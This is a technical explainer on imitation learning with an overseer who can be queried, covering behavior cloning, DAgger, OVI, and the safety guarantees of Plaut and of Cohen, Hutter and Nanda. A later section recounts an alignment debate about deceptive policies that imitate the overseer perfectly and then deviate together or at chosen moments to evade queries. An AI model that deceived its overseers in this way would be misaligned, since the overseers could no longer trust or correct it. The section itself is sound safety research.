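How much an imperfect oracle matters depends on how it fails. If true distances are up to three times the reported ones, each mistake can do three times as much harm, and the total harm can triple too. A worse failure is reporting an unfamiliar case as familiar. If this happens with 1 percent of the 300 or so wrong proposals in the payments example, there is no limit on the harm from about three mistakes, and any of them could be fatal. The actual share could be higher, since the vote and the detector may well fail in the same strange cases.

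The settings for p, k and ε also depend on the horizon. Plaut and colleagues say that a standard trick avoids the need to know it in advance. The imitator guesses a horizon, and each time it reaches the end of that horizon, it doubles the guess and starts again. The share of queries still goes to zero, but in general this method cannot make the total loss go to zero as well, because the early runs use less cautious settings. If the first run covers a million cases with n = 1, the bounds for all the runs add up to about six times the bound for the first, ignoring logarithmic factors. A designer can make that total small by starting with a very long horizon, but the imitator then makes more queries early on.

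### The unresolved case

Nobody has settled whether finite VC dimension is enough when the adversary is unrestricted. The bucket algorithm works for some classes with finite VC dimension and infinite Littlestone dimension, but the argument for it does not extend to two features. With one feature, splitting the bucket that contains the limit leaves the limit in a single bucket of half the width, so the possible loss halves. With two features, the buckets are small cells in a square, and the boundary of a scoring rule is a line that crosses many of them. Halving the cells' width roughly doubles the number that the line crosses, so the possible loss stays about the same at each stage.

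Recent work on a related problem suggests that the answer may depend on whether the adversary can react to the imitator. In *sequential prediction with abstention*, most cases are drawn independently from one distribution, and an adversary inserts others, always with correct answers. The learner may decline to predict, and is penalized for declining only on the ordinary cases. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that if the adversary fixes its insertions in advance, every class of finite VC dimension d can be learned without knowing the distribution. The bound on errors over T cases is of order d²·T^(3/4). For a payment limit, where d = 1, that is about 31,600 errors in a million cases, ignoring constants.

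If the adversary reacts, the proof covers only classes that also have a finite *reduction dimension*, another measure of complexity. The paper conjectures that finite VC dimension is enough there too, but leaves the question open. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (November 2026) also considers classes of finite reduction dimension for adversaries that react. Settling whether finite VC dimension is enough would not answer the question that Plaut and colleagues leave open, because their unrestricted adversary chooses every case and the imitator has no ordinary ones to learn from.

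## When the imitator's actions decide what it faces next

The guarantees so far compare the imitator's actions with what the overseer would have done in the same cases. But a wrong action can lead to cases the overseer would never have met. Suppose the finance officer always refuses a certain fraudulent supplier, who soon gives up. If the imitator approves one of the supplier's invoices, more will follow, with forged paperwork unlike anything in the officer's records. The imitator then has no good example to copy and is likely to go wrong again, a problem researchers call *compounding error*.

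The amount of harm depends on whether the environment restarts. In many tasks it does, and the horizon T is then the number of decisions in one *episode*, such as a race or a game.

### Copying a recording

The simplest kind of imitation is *behavior cloning*, in which the designer records the overseer at work and fits a policy to the recorded cases and actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied its weakness in a racing game where the imitator learns to steer a kart by copying a human player. A good player stays on the track, so the recordings contain few views from the grass. An imitator that takes one bend badly may end up on the grass without having learned how to get back.

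Suppose a race has T decisions and, in the player's own races, the imitator would disagree with the player on a share ε of them on average. The chance that the imitator departs from the player's path during a race is at most Tε, and a departure adds at most T wrong decisions. On average, the imitator therefore makes at most T²ε more wrong decisions per race than the player. With 100 decisions per race and an ε of 1 in 1,000, this limit is 10 extra wrong decisions per race, although the imitator would disagree with the player on only 0.1 decisions per race along the player's own path. With 300 decisions per race, the limit is 90.

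No better bound holds in general. An imitator might fail at the first bend in 10 percent of races and drive perfectly in the rest. Its average error on the player's path is still 1 in 1,000, but each failure can lead to mistakes throughout the race. If the errors were spread evenly over the race, the loss would be about 4.9 decisions.

The problem persists in robotics. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leads to views the robot never saw in training, and warns that a robot with low imitation error may still fail when it acts on its own.

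### DAgger: asking on the imitator's own path

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting examples in the places where the imitator actually goes. Their method is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The overseer drives some races, and the imitator fits a policy to the recording.
2. The imitator drives some races with its current policy. For every case it meets, the overseer shows the right action.
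3. The imitator adds these answers to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
4. After many repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the designer keeps the policy that does best in test races.

The imitator now drives onto the grass during training, and the overseer shows it how to get back.

Each repetition is one round of online learning. The imitator chooses a policy, and its loss is the share of cases on its own path where it disagrees with the overseer. The cases change whenever the policy does, so batch learning theory does not apply, but regret bounds still do because they hold for any sequence of losses. Suppose the best single policy in the class disagrees with the overseer on 1 percent of all the cases collected, and the imitator's average regret per round is 0.5 percentage points. The policies it used then disagree with the overseer on an average of 1.5 percent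 of cases, so at least one of them disagrees on at most 1.5 percent of the cases on its own path.

Ross and colleagues show that about T rounds are enough to bring average regret down to order 1/T if the imitator can drive unlimited races in each round. With only a few races per round, their bound requires about T² rounds. Ignoring constants, races of 100 decisions would then require 10,000 rounds and about a million answers from the overseer, since DAgger does not try to limit how often it asks.

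A low error rate on the imitator's own path is more useful than the same rate on the overseer's. Let ε now be the error rate on the imitator's path, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the overseer takes over immediately afterwards. The imitator's extra cost is then at most uTε. The proof compares races in which the imitator makes the first few decisions and the overseer makes the rest. Moving the handover one decision later changes a single decision, which adds at most u to the total cost if the imitator gets it wrong. After T such moves, the imitator makes every decision in the race.

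If the overseer can always get the kart back on course within five decisions, u is about 5. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the kart then loses at most 0.5 decisions in a race of 100. But if any wrong turn wrecks the kart for the rest of the race, u is 100 and the bound is 10, the same as for behavior cloning. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on the overseer being able to recover from mistakes.

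### When a recording is enough

In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra showed that copying a recording need not lead to quadratic growth. Viano, Moulin and colleagues summarize the result in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), writing that the apparent gap between behavior cloning and interactive methods disappears if the imitator can accurately represent the overseer's policy.

A simple version of the argument covers an overseer who always takes the same action in the same case and whose policy belongs to a class of N policies:

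1. Record m complete races, and choose any policy in the class that agrees with every recorded action.
2. Consider a policy that would depart from the overseer's actions at some point in more than a share ρ of races. It agrees with all m recordings with a probability of at most (1 − ρ)^m.
3. Set ρ to ln(N/δ)/m. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the recordings then rule out every such policy.
4. The chosen policy therefore drives exactly as the overseer would in all but a share ρ of races, and loses at most T decisions in each of the others. Its average loss is at most Tρ.

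With 1,024 policies, 1,000 recorded races and 99 percent confidence, ρ is about 1.2 percent. The loss is at most 1.2 decisions in a race of 100 and 3.5 in a race of 300, so this bound grows in proportion to T.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound. The quadratic growth appears if one assumes that an imitator that departs in 1.2 percent of races also gets 1.2 percent of all decisions on the overseer's path wrong. T²ε would then be about 115 for a race of 100 decisions. If the imitator departs only once in each of those races, ε is a hundred times smaller and T²ε is again about 1.2.

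The argument needs several premises. Besides realizability, it needs a class that does not grow with the length of the episode. If the overseer could follow a different one of the 1,024 policies at each of the 100 steps, the class would have 1,024^100 members and ρ would rise to about 70 percent. (The full result also covers overseers who act partly at random, but the error then shrinks more slowly as recordings accumulate.)

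The imitator must also be able to match the overseer's actions exactly, which is unrealistic if the action is a real number such as a steering angle. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) contrasts discrete problems, where errors compound at most quadratically, with continuous control, where they can grow exponentially. For example, a one-millimeter deviation that grows by 10 percent per step reaches almost 14 meters after 100 steps.

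Finally, the argument needs many complete episodes. An overseer whose environment never restarts provides only one (m = 1), which makes the bound useless.

### When interaction still helps

The imitator may be unable to represent the overseer's policy, for example because it is a smaller neural network. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies imitators that cannot copy the overseer everywhere and need interaction to learn which of their mistakes are serious. In July 2026, Viano and colleagues found that interaction can also help in another way. If the imitator can ask the overseer about cases its own actions lead to, it may need to represent only the overseer's *value function*, which can be much simpler than the policy. This function gives the total reward to expect if the imitator takes a given action in a given case and the overseer makes all later decisions.

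Suppose, for example, that each invoice comes with two buttons, one leading to form A and the other to form B, and that the button for form A differs among 1,000 suppliers. The officer always chooses form A, though form B would work just as well if filled in correctly. To copy the officer's policy, an imitator must learn which button the officer presses for each supplier, and there are 2^1,000 possible patterns. The value function is simpler, because both buttons have the same value for every supplier.

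The imitator cannot exploit this simplicity if it learns only from recordings. With a new supplier, it guesses a button and reaches form B half the time. No recording shows how to fill in form B, so if there are two ways to do it, the imitator is wrong about a quarter of the time overall. A single query at form B would solve the problem for all suppliers.

Viano and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. Even with two-step episodes and only two candidate value functions, an imitator that relies on recordings may need a number of recordings proportional to the number of possible cases. On some problems with three cases, an imitator that derives its policy directly from value functions, as several existing methods do, loses at least 0.25 in expected reward however many recordings it has.

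The interactive algorithm OVI learns one step of the episode at a time. It runs the policies it has already learned for earlier steps to reach new cases, and asks the overseer what to do there. It then alternates between selecting the value function in its class that rates the overseer's actions highest relative to the learner's own, and raising the probability of actions that have high values under that function.

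The number of queries depends on the size of the class of value functions, not on the number of possible policies, but it can still be large. For ten-step episodes with a total reward of at most 1, limiting the shortfall to 0.1 takes on the order of a billion queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A variant reduces this to about 100,000, but the imitator must still run about as many trial episodes as before.

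In experiments on four standard control tasks, the overseer was a neural network with two layers of 64 neurons, and the imitators had between 2 and 64 neurons per layer. Behavior cloning and DAgger did well at full size but got worse as the imitator shrank. OVI did well even at the smallest size. DAgger's decline shows that interaction alone was not enough when the imitator tried to copy every action.

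In this table of Viano and colleagues' results, "yes" means that the number of examples need not grow with the number of possible cases, provided the class is small.

| What the imitator can represent | Recordings only | Queries on its own path |
|---|---|---|
| The reward for each action | No | No |
| The overseer's value function | No | Yes |
| The overseer's policy | Yes | Yes |

Knowing the rewards is not enough even with queries, because they show which cases are good but not which actions lead to them.

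### Heaven or Hell

DAgger and OVI both let a half-trained imitator act to find out which situations it reaches. That is acceptable in a racing game, but in an environment that never restarts, the imitator may be unable to recover from its first mistake. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this in *Safe Learning* with a problem they call Heaven or Hell. The agent chooses once between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

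Greater intelligence does not help an agent that must make this choice alone, because skipping an untried action could mean missing Heaven and trying it could lead to Hell. An imitator can instead ask the overseer before it acts.

The usual measure compares the imitator's actions with the overseer's only in the cases the imitator meets, so it would miss the disaster. Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and the imitator goes to Hell at the first step. Every action in Hell gives the same reward, so the imitator makes only one mistake in 10,000 steps. In the terms used for DAgger, ε is 1 in 10,000, and the size of the loss appears only in u, which is 9,999.

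Plaut and colleagues therefore compare two separate runs from the same starting distribution, one by the overseer and one by the imitator:

$$\text{Regret}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t^m,\pi^m(x_t^m))-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here r is the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. At step t, the overseer reaches case x_t^m and the imitator reaches case x_t. If the overseer goes to Heaven and the imitator goes to Hell, the regret is T − 1, which is 9,999 when T = 10,000.

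With this definition, sublinear regret is a meaningful goal even when some errors are irreversible. An imitator that enters Hell at the first step with probability p has regret p(T − 1), which is sublinear only if p goes to zero as T grows.

### Worse cases and worse actions

The third reduction in *Safe Learning* shows that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the overseer. It applies to the algorithm that asks for help in unfamiliar cases, without any changes. The proof adds and subtracts the reward the overseer would get by making a single decision in each of the imitator's cases:

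$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t^m,\pi^m(x_t^m))-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))\right]}_{\text{worse cases}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,a_t)\right]}_{\text{worse actions}}$$

In Heaven or Hell, all the regret comes from worse cases.

To bound that part, Plaut and colleagues measure how much the two runs diverge. Let Δ_t be the largest amount, over all sets of cases, by which the overseer's chance of being in the set at step t exceeds the imitator's. Both runs start from the same distribution, so Δ_1 is zero. At each step, Δ_t can grow only because the imitator's action leads to different next cases than the overseer's action would have in the same situation.

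The guarantee against catastrophe limits the total growth. The previous section's bound on total loss, R, holds for every payoff that satisfies local generalization, and since the imitator never observes the payoffs, we can choose them after the fact. For each step, we pick any set of next cases and set the payoff to the probability that the next case is in that set. The imitator's total loss in these payoffs is at most R, so the total drift is also at most R, and Δ_t never exceeds R.

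A drift of R can reduce the reward by at most R per step, or TR in total. If the reward itself satisfies local generalization, it can also serve as the payoff, so worse actions add at most R and the regret is at most (T + 1)R. Otherwise, the regret is at most TR plus the number of mistakes. In the payments example, with a million cases, R = 0.03 and 300 mistakes, that is 30,300, or about 3 percent of the highest possible reward.

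This also limits the chance of a disaster late in the run, which would add little to the regret. An imitator that always entered Hell 1,000 steps before the end of a million-step run would have a regret of only 1,000. But Δ_t is at most R at every step, including the last, so the imitator's chance of being in Hell can never exceed the overseer's by more than R.

### Theorem 10

Combining the three reductions gives Plaut and colleagues' main result, Theorem 10. It assumes the following:

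- The conditions of Theorem 6 on the policy class and the cases hold (VC dimension d with smooth cases, or Littlestone dimension d).
- The probabilities of the next case satisfy local generalization. In case x, replacing the overseer's action with the one the overseer would take in case x′ changes the chance of landing in any set of next cases by at most L‖x − x′‖.

With n numbers per case, the theorem states that

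$$\text{regret}=O\!\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right)$$

If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the 1/σ term again disappears. The algorithm is the one from Theorem 6, so the bound on queries is the same and also grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). As the horizon grows, the imitator's average reward approaches or exceeds the overseer's, and the share of cases in which it asks the overseer goes to zero. This holds even though some errors are irreversible, the environment never restarts and the imitator never observes a reward.

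Maillard and colleagues (2019) and Kosoy (2019) proved earlier guarantees for agents with an overseer, but these required a finite number of possible cases, so that the agent could ask about every one over a long enough horizon. Plaut and colleagues also point out that their bound has the same exponent as a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko for agents that can recover from every error.

Convergence is slow. For a payment limit (n = 1, d = 1), with amounts scaled from 0 to 1, L = 1 and σ = 0.5, the bound on the average shortfall, ignoring constants, is about 50 percent of the maximum reward after a million cases and 3 percent after a trillion.

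Local generalization is also stricter here than it may seem. If two payments are a cent apart, one just below the officer's limit and one just above, the officer approves the first and refuses the second. The condition then requires approval and refusal to lead to almost the same distribution of next cases. With L at 0.001 per dollar, the probability of any set of next cases may differ by at most 0.00001. A supplier who resubmits every refused invoice the next day breaks this condition, even if each resubmission does little harm. So does any environment in which the case and the action determine the next case exactly, if approval and refusal lead to different ones. As with the X-ray spots, a different numerical description of the cases could restore the condition, but the designer would already have to know the limit to construct it.

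## Bayesian imitation of overseers who act at random

Plaut and colleagues' guarantees require a measure of how similar two cases are and an overseer who always does the same thing in the same case. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, assumes neither. The overseer may act at random, with probabilities that depend on everything that has happened so far. The environment may respond in any way and never has to restart.

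The imitator instead needs a list of candidate policies. This policy class must be finite or countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It must contain the overseer's true policy, and every policy must start with a positive *prior weight*, with the weights adding up to 1. Countability excludes little in principle, since all the policies that a computer program can carry out fit on one list. For that list, Cohen and colleagues suggest halving the weight for each extra bit of program length.

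### One step by hand

Halving and the Standard Optimal Algorithm strike out every policy that disagrees with an answer. That doesn't work for an overseer who acts at random, because a single answer rarely proves a policy wrong. Cohen and colleagues' imitator adjusts weights instead. In each round, it does the following:

1. It ranks the policies by their current weight and selects a *top set*. A policy belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies ranked above it. The designer chooses α, a small positive number.
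2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives to that action. It takes the action with that probability.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the overseer and takes the overseer's action.
4. If it asked, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to the overseer's action, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If it didn't ask, the weights stay the same.

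Suppose the finance officer sends some invoices to an auditor at random, and the class contains just two policies. Under the light policy the officer sends 10 percent of invoices, and under the strict policy 40 percent. Each policy has a prior weight of 0.5, and α is 0.01.

| | Approve | Audit | Ask the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light policy | 90% | 10% | |
| Strict policy | 60% | 40% | |
| Imitator, first round | 60% | 10% | 30% |

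When the imitator asks, the light policy's weight rises to 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 if the officer approves and falls to 0.2 if the officer orders an audit. If the officer really follows the light policy, the strict policy's weight drops below 0.01 after about 20 queries, spread over some 70 invoices. Only the light policy is then left in the top set, so no probability is left over for asking, and the imitator never asks again.

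Using the lowest probability makes the imitator cautious. As long as the true policy is in the top set, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the overseer would. Queries add a little to this. In the first round the imitator orders an audit with a probability of 10 percent on its own and another 3 percent by asking, which makes 13 percent compared with the officer's 10. In general, an imitator that asks with probability θ makes each action at most 1 + θ times as likely as the overseer would, and it never takes an action that the overseer would never take. Averaging the two policies would have produced audits 25 percent of the time. (Cohen and Hutter had earlier built similar caution into an agent that pursues reward.)

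The rule is simpler if every policy in the class is deterministic. Whenever two top policies disagree, each action's lowest probability across the top set is zero, so the imitator asks. With the 1,024 payment limits and a small enough α, it makes no mistakes but may have to ask 1,023 times.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the true policy, A the number of actions and θ_t the query probability in round t. Theorem 1 limits the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities over an unlimited horizon:

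$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\theta_t^{3}\right]\le s,\qquad s=\frac{A}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Since the sum of cubes is finite, the query probability must go to zero, but the number of queries can still grow forever. If the query probability in round t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million rounds and never stop. The theorem implies that the expected number of queries in T rounds is at most T^(2/3)·s^(1/3), so the share of rounds with a query goes to zero. The cube arises because the usual results on Bayesian prediction limit the sum of squared errors on data that the learner sees, and this imitator sees the overseer's choice only with probability θ, which adds a third factor.

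Theorem 2 concerns the risk that the imitator wrongly drops the true policy. The probability that the true policy stays in the top set forever is at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{w}$$

or 98 percent in the audit example. If the officer follows the light policy but the first four answers all happen to be audits (a 1 in 10,000 chance), the light policy's weight falls to 0.004 and it leaves the top set. With only the strict policy left, the imitator has no reason to ask, so it never discovers its error. A smaller α makes this less likely but keeps the imitator asking for longer.

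Theorem 3 states that the imitator's own choices approach the overseer's. If p_t(a) is the probability that the imitator takes action a without asking, and π^m_t(a) is the overseer's probability, then, provided the true policy stays in the top set,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\Big(\sum_a\left|p_t(a)-\pi^m_t(a)\right|\Big)^{3}\right]\le\frac{s}{1-\alpha/w}$$

This follows almost directly from Theorem 1. Each p_t(a) is at most the overseer's probability of a, so the differences in one round sum to the probability of a query.

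The last result, Theorem 5, concerns whole sequences of events. It requires that the environment and the overseer respond in the same way whether the imitator or the overseer chose an action. Let b be the probability of some bad event within T rounds if the overseer makes every decision. The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true policy stays in the top set is at most

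$$\frac{T^{2}s}{\left(\ln\frac{T^{2}s}{27\,b}-3\ln\ln\left(1+\frac{T^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,b^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}$$

This bound goes to zero as b does, but extremely slowly. The proof multiplies the factors 1 + θ from all the rounds, and ten rounds with a query probability of 0.3 can make an event 1.3^10, or about 14, times as likely. Even with only two policies, s is 120 million in the audit example. For the formula to guarantee that a bad event's probability stays under 1 percent over just 100 invoices, the event's probability under the officer would have to be below about 10^−21,400.

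The result is much stronger when b is zero, meaning that the overseer would never cause the event. The imitator can then cause the event only after the true policy has left the top set, so the total chance that it does so is at most α/w, however long it runs. Cohen and colleagues point out that their result requires no upper limit on how bad an event can be, whereas earlier work on imitation required one.

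This is consistent with the theorem about the overseer with one exception in a narrow band, where every mistake was fatal and no imitator with rare queries could survive. Suppose 31,623 equally weighted policies each take action 1 in their own section and action 0 elsewhere. If α is below 1 in 31,623, Cohen and colleagues' imitator asks the first time a case falls in each section, until it finds the right one. It makes no mistakes, but it may need 31,622 queries, not 1,000. The impossibility proof adds more sections as the horizon grows, whereas Cohen and colleagues fix the class and the overseer before letting the horizon grow, so the queries eventually become rare.

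### A test with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested their imitator on a simulated travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients by specifying four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the employee says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A policy is therefore 12 probabilities with three possible values each, which makes 3^12 = 531,441 policies. A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own, so a client who always wants a Michelin star quits after one recommendation without it.

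With α set to 10^−14, the imitator asked the employee an average of about 487 times per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and no client ever quit. That is 1.5 percent of all steps. Clients want a restaurant in only three steps out of eight, and every policy does nothing in the others, so the imitator asked on roughly 4 percent of the steps with a request.

In one run, the imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps. The policy with nearly all the weight gave one combination of features a probability of 22 percent. The imitator chose that combination on its own only 11 percent of the time, because another policy, with about one four-millionth of the weight, gave it a probability of 11 percent.

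If all policies start with equal weight, Theorem 1's bound for these settings is about 2 × 10^50. The sum of cubes it limits can't exceed the expected number of queries, which was about 487. Converted into queries, the bound allows 6 × 10^19 in 32,768 steps, and it falls below one query per step only after about 2 × 10^50 steps. In practice, then, the experiment provides the only evidence that the imitator rarely queries the overseer.

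The bound is so large partly because it depends only on α, w and the number of actions. It must therefore hold for every class and environment with the same three values, including classes in which each query rules out a single policy. The travel agency is an easier case, since every answer about a client is evidence about four of the 12 numbers. But even if each query ruled out only one policy for certain, 531,440 queries would be enough, so most of the gap comes from the proof technique.

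Because α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better bound is possible. They suggest having the imitator always ask at first, then using the resulting weights as the new prior. The true policy's weight roughly doubles at each step if half of the policies disagree with the overseer each time, but it hardly rises if each wrong policy disagrees only once, each at a different time.

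### Countable classes and Littlestone dimension

The class of all payment limits that are fractions of a dollar is countable, so Cohen and colleagues' theorems apply to it, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) explains how both can be true. Lu considers an overseer whose decisions involve no chance, who fixes the policy before the first case and who checks every decision. Lu lets the bound on the imitator's mistakes depend on the overseer's policy but not on the cases, and proves that such a bound exists for every policy in a class if and only if the class is a countable union of classes of finite Littlestone dimension.

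To show that these classes are learnable, Lu numbers the smaller classes, here called groups, and runs a copy of the Standard Optimal Algorithm for each. In every round, the imitator follows the copy with the lowest score, which is the group's number plus the mistakes its copy would have made so far. If the true policy is in group k, which has dimension d, that group's score never exceeds d + k, so the imitator never follows a copy with a higher score. It therefore follows only the first d + k groups and makes at most d + k mistakes with each, for a total of at most (d + k)² mistakes.

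For whole-dollar limits with no maximum, group 1 could contain the limit of 1 dollar, group 2 the limits of 2 and 3 dollars, group 3 the limits from 4 to 7 dollars, and so on. A limit of 1,000 dollars falls in group 10, which has dimension 9, so the bound is 19² = 361 mistakes. A search designed for this class makes only about 20 mistakes, but Lu's method works for any class of this kind.

Conversely, if an imitator has a mistake bound for each overseer, we can put all policies with a bound of n into group n. The imitator makes at most n mistakes on any policy in that group, so by Littlestone's theorem the group's dimension is at most n.

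Payment limits that can be any real number don't form such a union. Even if payments are independent and uniform, no imitator is guaranteed to eventually stop making mistakes for every real-valued limit, although its mistakes can become very rare. Lu also shows that assuming cases are independent doesn't make more classes learnable if the bound must hold for every distribution.

Every countable class meets Lu's condition, with one policy in each group, but so do some uncountable classes. For example, if the favored supplier's identifier could be any real number, there would be uncountably many policies, but the Littlestone dimension would still be 1. Cohen and colleagues' method can't handle this class, because no prior can give each of uncountably many policies a positive weight. But their theorems cover overseers who act at random and answer only when asked, and Lu's do not.

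A designer can calculate a uniform bound in advance, but not an overseer-dependent bound, whose size depends on a policy that nobody knows yet. The same problem affects safety in Cohen and colleagues' method, because α has to be well below w, and they say they can offer no general guidance on estimating w.

### The debate over harmful policies

A list of all programs contains some that would be dangerous to follow. One of them might predict the overseer perfectly for years to keep its weight high, then give a false prediction when that best serves a goal of its own. Keeping such programs from gaining influence over a learning system is part of what AI safety researchers call *inner alignment*. Cohen (2021) argued in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, that the new imitator limits what these programs can achieve. A harmful policy in the top set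 can make the imitator ask the overseer, but it can't make it do anything the true policy rules out.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that the number of queries would be acceptable. Suppose there are N policies, one of them correct and the rest harmful, and N decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the harmful policies would take the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single harmful policy would not take the right action. The imitator has to query the overseer every time, so the number of queries grows like 1/w. Christiano thought w could easily be below 2^(−10^14), which would give 1/w more than 30 trillion digits. Cohen agreed that the dependence on w could be no better than this and added that the proven bound was worse.

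But Cohen considered the example unrealistic. In practice, at least half of the wrong policies would fail to predict an ordinary observation such as the next paragraph of text, so the first queries would eliminate them. The policies left would be able to predict the overseer but would err on purpose. The important quantity is then the total weight of these harmful policies relative to the weight of the correct one.

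Vanessa Kosoy, who had worked on similar methods, sketched an algorithm whose queries depend on exactly this ratio. It assumes two possible actions, policies that involve no chance, a correct policy with a prior weight of at least δ, and harmful policies with a total weight of at most ε. The policies that fit all past answers vote with their prior weights. The imitator acts if nobody votes for the other action, or if one action leads by more than ε. Otherwise it asks. The number of queries is of order

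$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

At first, each query removes about half of the remaining weight. Once the remaining weight is close to ε, each query removes at least one policy of weight δ or more, of which there can be only about ε/δ. If δ is one in a million and ε is one in 10,000, the total is about 113 queries, ignoring constants, whereas asking at every disagreement could take a million.

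A lead of more than ε means the harmful policies can't have decided the vote. But the harmless ones may still be wrong. Kosoy assumed that following them is safe and said this needed a formal justification. The assumption fails in the example with 31,623 sections, where thousands of innocent but mistaken policies would outvote the correct one and the first mistake would be fatal.

Christiano accepted that the sketch settled the number of queries for deterministic overseers, and expected something like (ε/δ)² queries for those who act at random. The size of ε/δ remained an open question, and Christiano gave a significant probability to its being 2^100 or more. If the shortest harmful program is 100 bits shorter than the correct one, adding 100 arbitrary bits to it gives about 2^100 harmful programs that are no longer than the correct one. A 100-bit difference would not be surprising for programs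 of a trillion bits.

Cohen expected the harmful program to be longer, because it has to work out what the overseer would do and also decide when to deviate. The part that predicts the overseer should be shorter on its own. Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the program that generates it. A short program could write out a longer program that simulates a human and then run it. Neither had a proof, and whether the approach is feasible depends on who is right. At a ratio of 2^100, even Kosoy's algorithm would need about 10^30 queries.

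They also disagreed about timing. Cohen thought that many harmful policies would act at the same few important moments, so one query could eliminate many of them. Spreading out would help harmful policies as a group by exhausting the overseer's patience, but no single policy would gain by acting at a worse moment. Christiano answered that a capable harmful policy would act when fewer others do, because the imitator is almost certain to query the overseer when many would act at once.

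Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term inner alignment, suggested that harmful policies might all imitate the overseer until the correct policy had dropped out of the top set, and then deviate together. Cohen answered that a small enough α prevents this. Koen Holtman gave a numerical example. Suppose there are 10^10 equally weighted policies, and all the harmful ones behave perfectly until the same moment. If α is 10^−4, the top set contains only 10,000 policies, and the correct one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If α is 10^−11, the top set contains all 10^10 policies, so the correct one can trigger a query. This fits Theorem 2, which guarantees nothing when α is larger than w.

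Hubinger had first objected that Cohen assumed the problem away, because developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts one network step by step and gives them no list of weighted policies to consult. Hubinger withdrew the claim that Cohen had assumed the problem away after Rohin Shah pointed out that Bayesian updating also selects among programs and can select a harmful one. Hubinger still thought that most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. Kosoy considered that a separate problem and suggested approximating the top set by training several networks from different starting points and checking whether they agree.

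Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. Vlad Mikulik similarly worried that such networks might share the same errors, with none resembling the overseer. Cohen agreed that this could happen and claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning. If the networks do share errors, they could all agree on the same wrong action, and the imitator would take it without asking the overseer.

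## Overseers who are inconsistent or outside the policy class

The imitators described so far are reliable only if the overseer's true policy is in the policy class. Even Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, which lets the overseer act at random, needs a policy in its class with exactly the right probabilities. A finance officer with a limit of 700 dollars can violate this assumption in four ways:

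- The officer makes random slips, clicking the wrong button on one payment in 20.
- The officer's rule is outside the class. For example, the officer also refuses payments between 450 and 500 dollars, a range that fraudulent suppliers favor, and no single limit can reproduce this.
- The rule drifts, as when the officer raises the limit by a few cents a day to keep up with prices.
- The officer reacts to the imitator, for example by becoming stricter after it approves several large payments in a row.

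### When the best rule still errs

Ben-David and colleagues showed that the Littlestone dimension d also determines how low an imitator can keep its regret against the best policy in the class. With full feedback, the best expected regret that an imitator can guarantee over T cases satisfies

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8}\,dT}\;\le\;\text{regret}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,dT\ln T}$$

For the upper bound, the imitator needs a finite list of candidates, even if the class is infinite. The Standard Optimal Algorithm would make at most d mistakes in learning whichever policy is best. The imitator creates one candidate for every set of at most d rounds, and each candidate runs the algorithm on the assumption that it errs in exactly those rounds. One of these roughly T^d candidates always agrees with the best policy, and the imitator takes a weighted vote among them.

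In the lower-bound proof, the adversary follows a path down a mistake tree, repeats each case T/d times and chooses every answer by coin toss, so the imitator is right half the time on average. But at each case one answer comes up a little more often by chance, and some policy in the class gives the more frequent answer at every case on the path. With 1,024 limits and 10,000 payments, no imitator can guarantee an expected regret below 112, and a weighted vote among the limits guarantees at most 186.

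Now take the officer who refuses payments between 450 and 500 dollars. If payments spread evenly between 0 and 1,024 dollars, the best limit is wrong about roughly 5 percent of them. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a bound for this situation. If the best of N policies makes M errors, the imitator makes at most

$$M+\sqrt{2M\ln N}+\ln N$$

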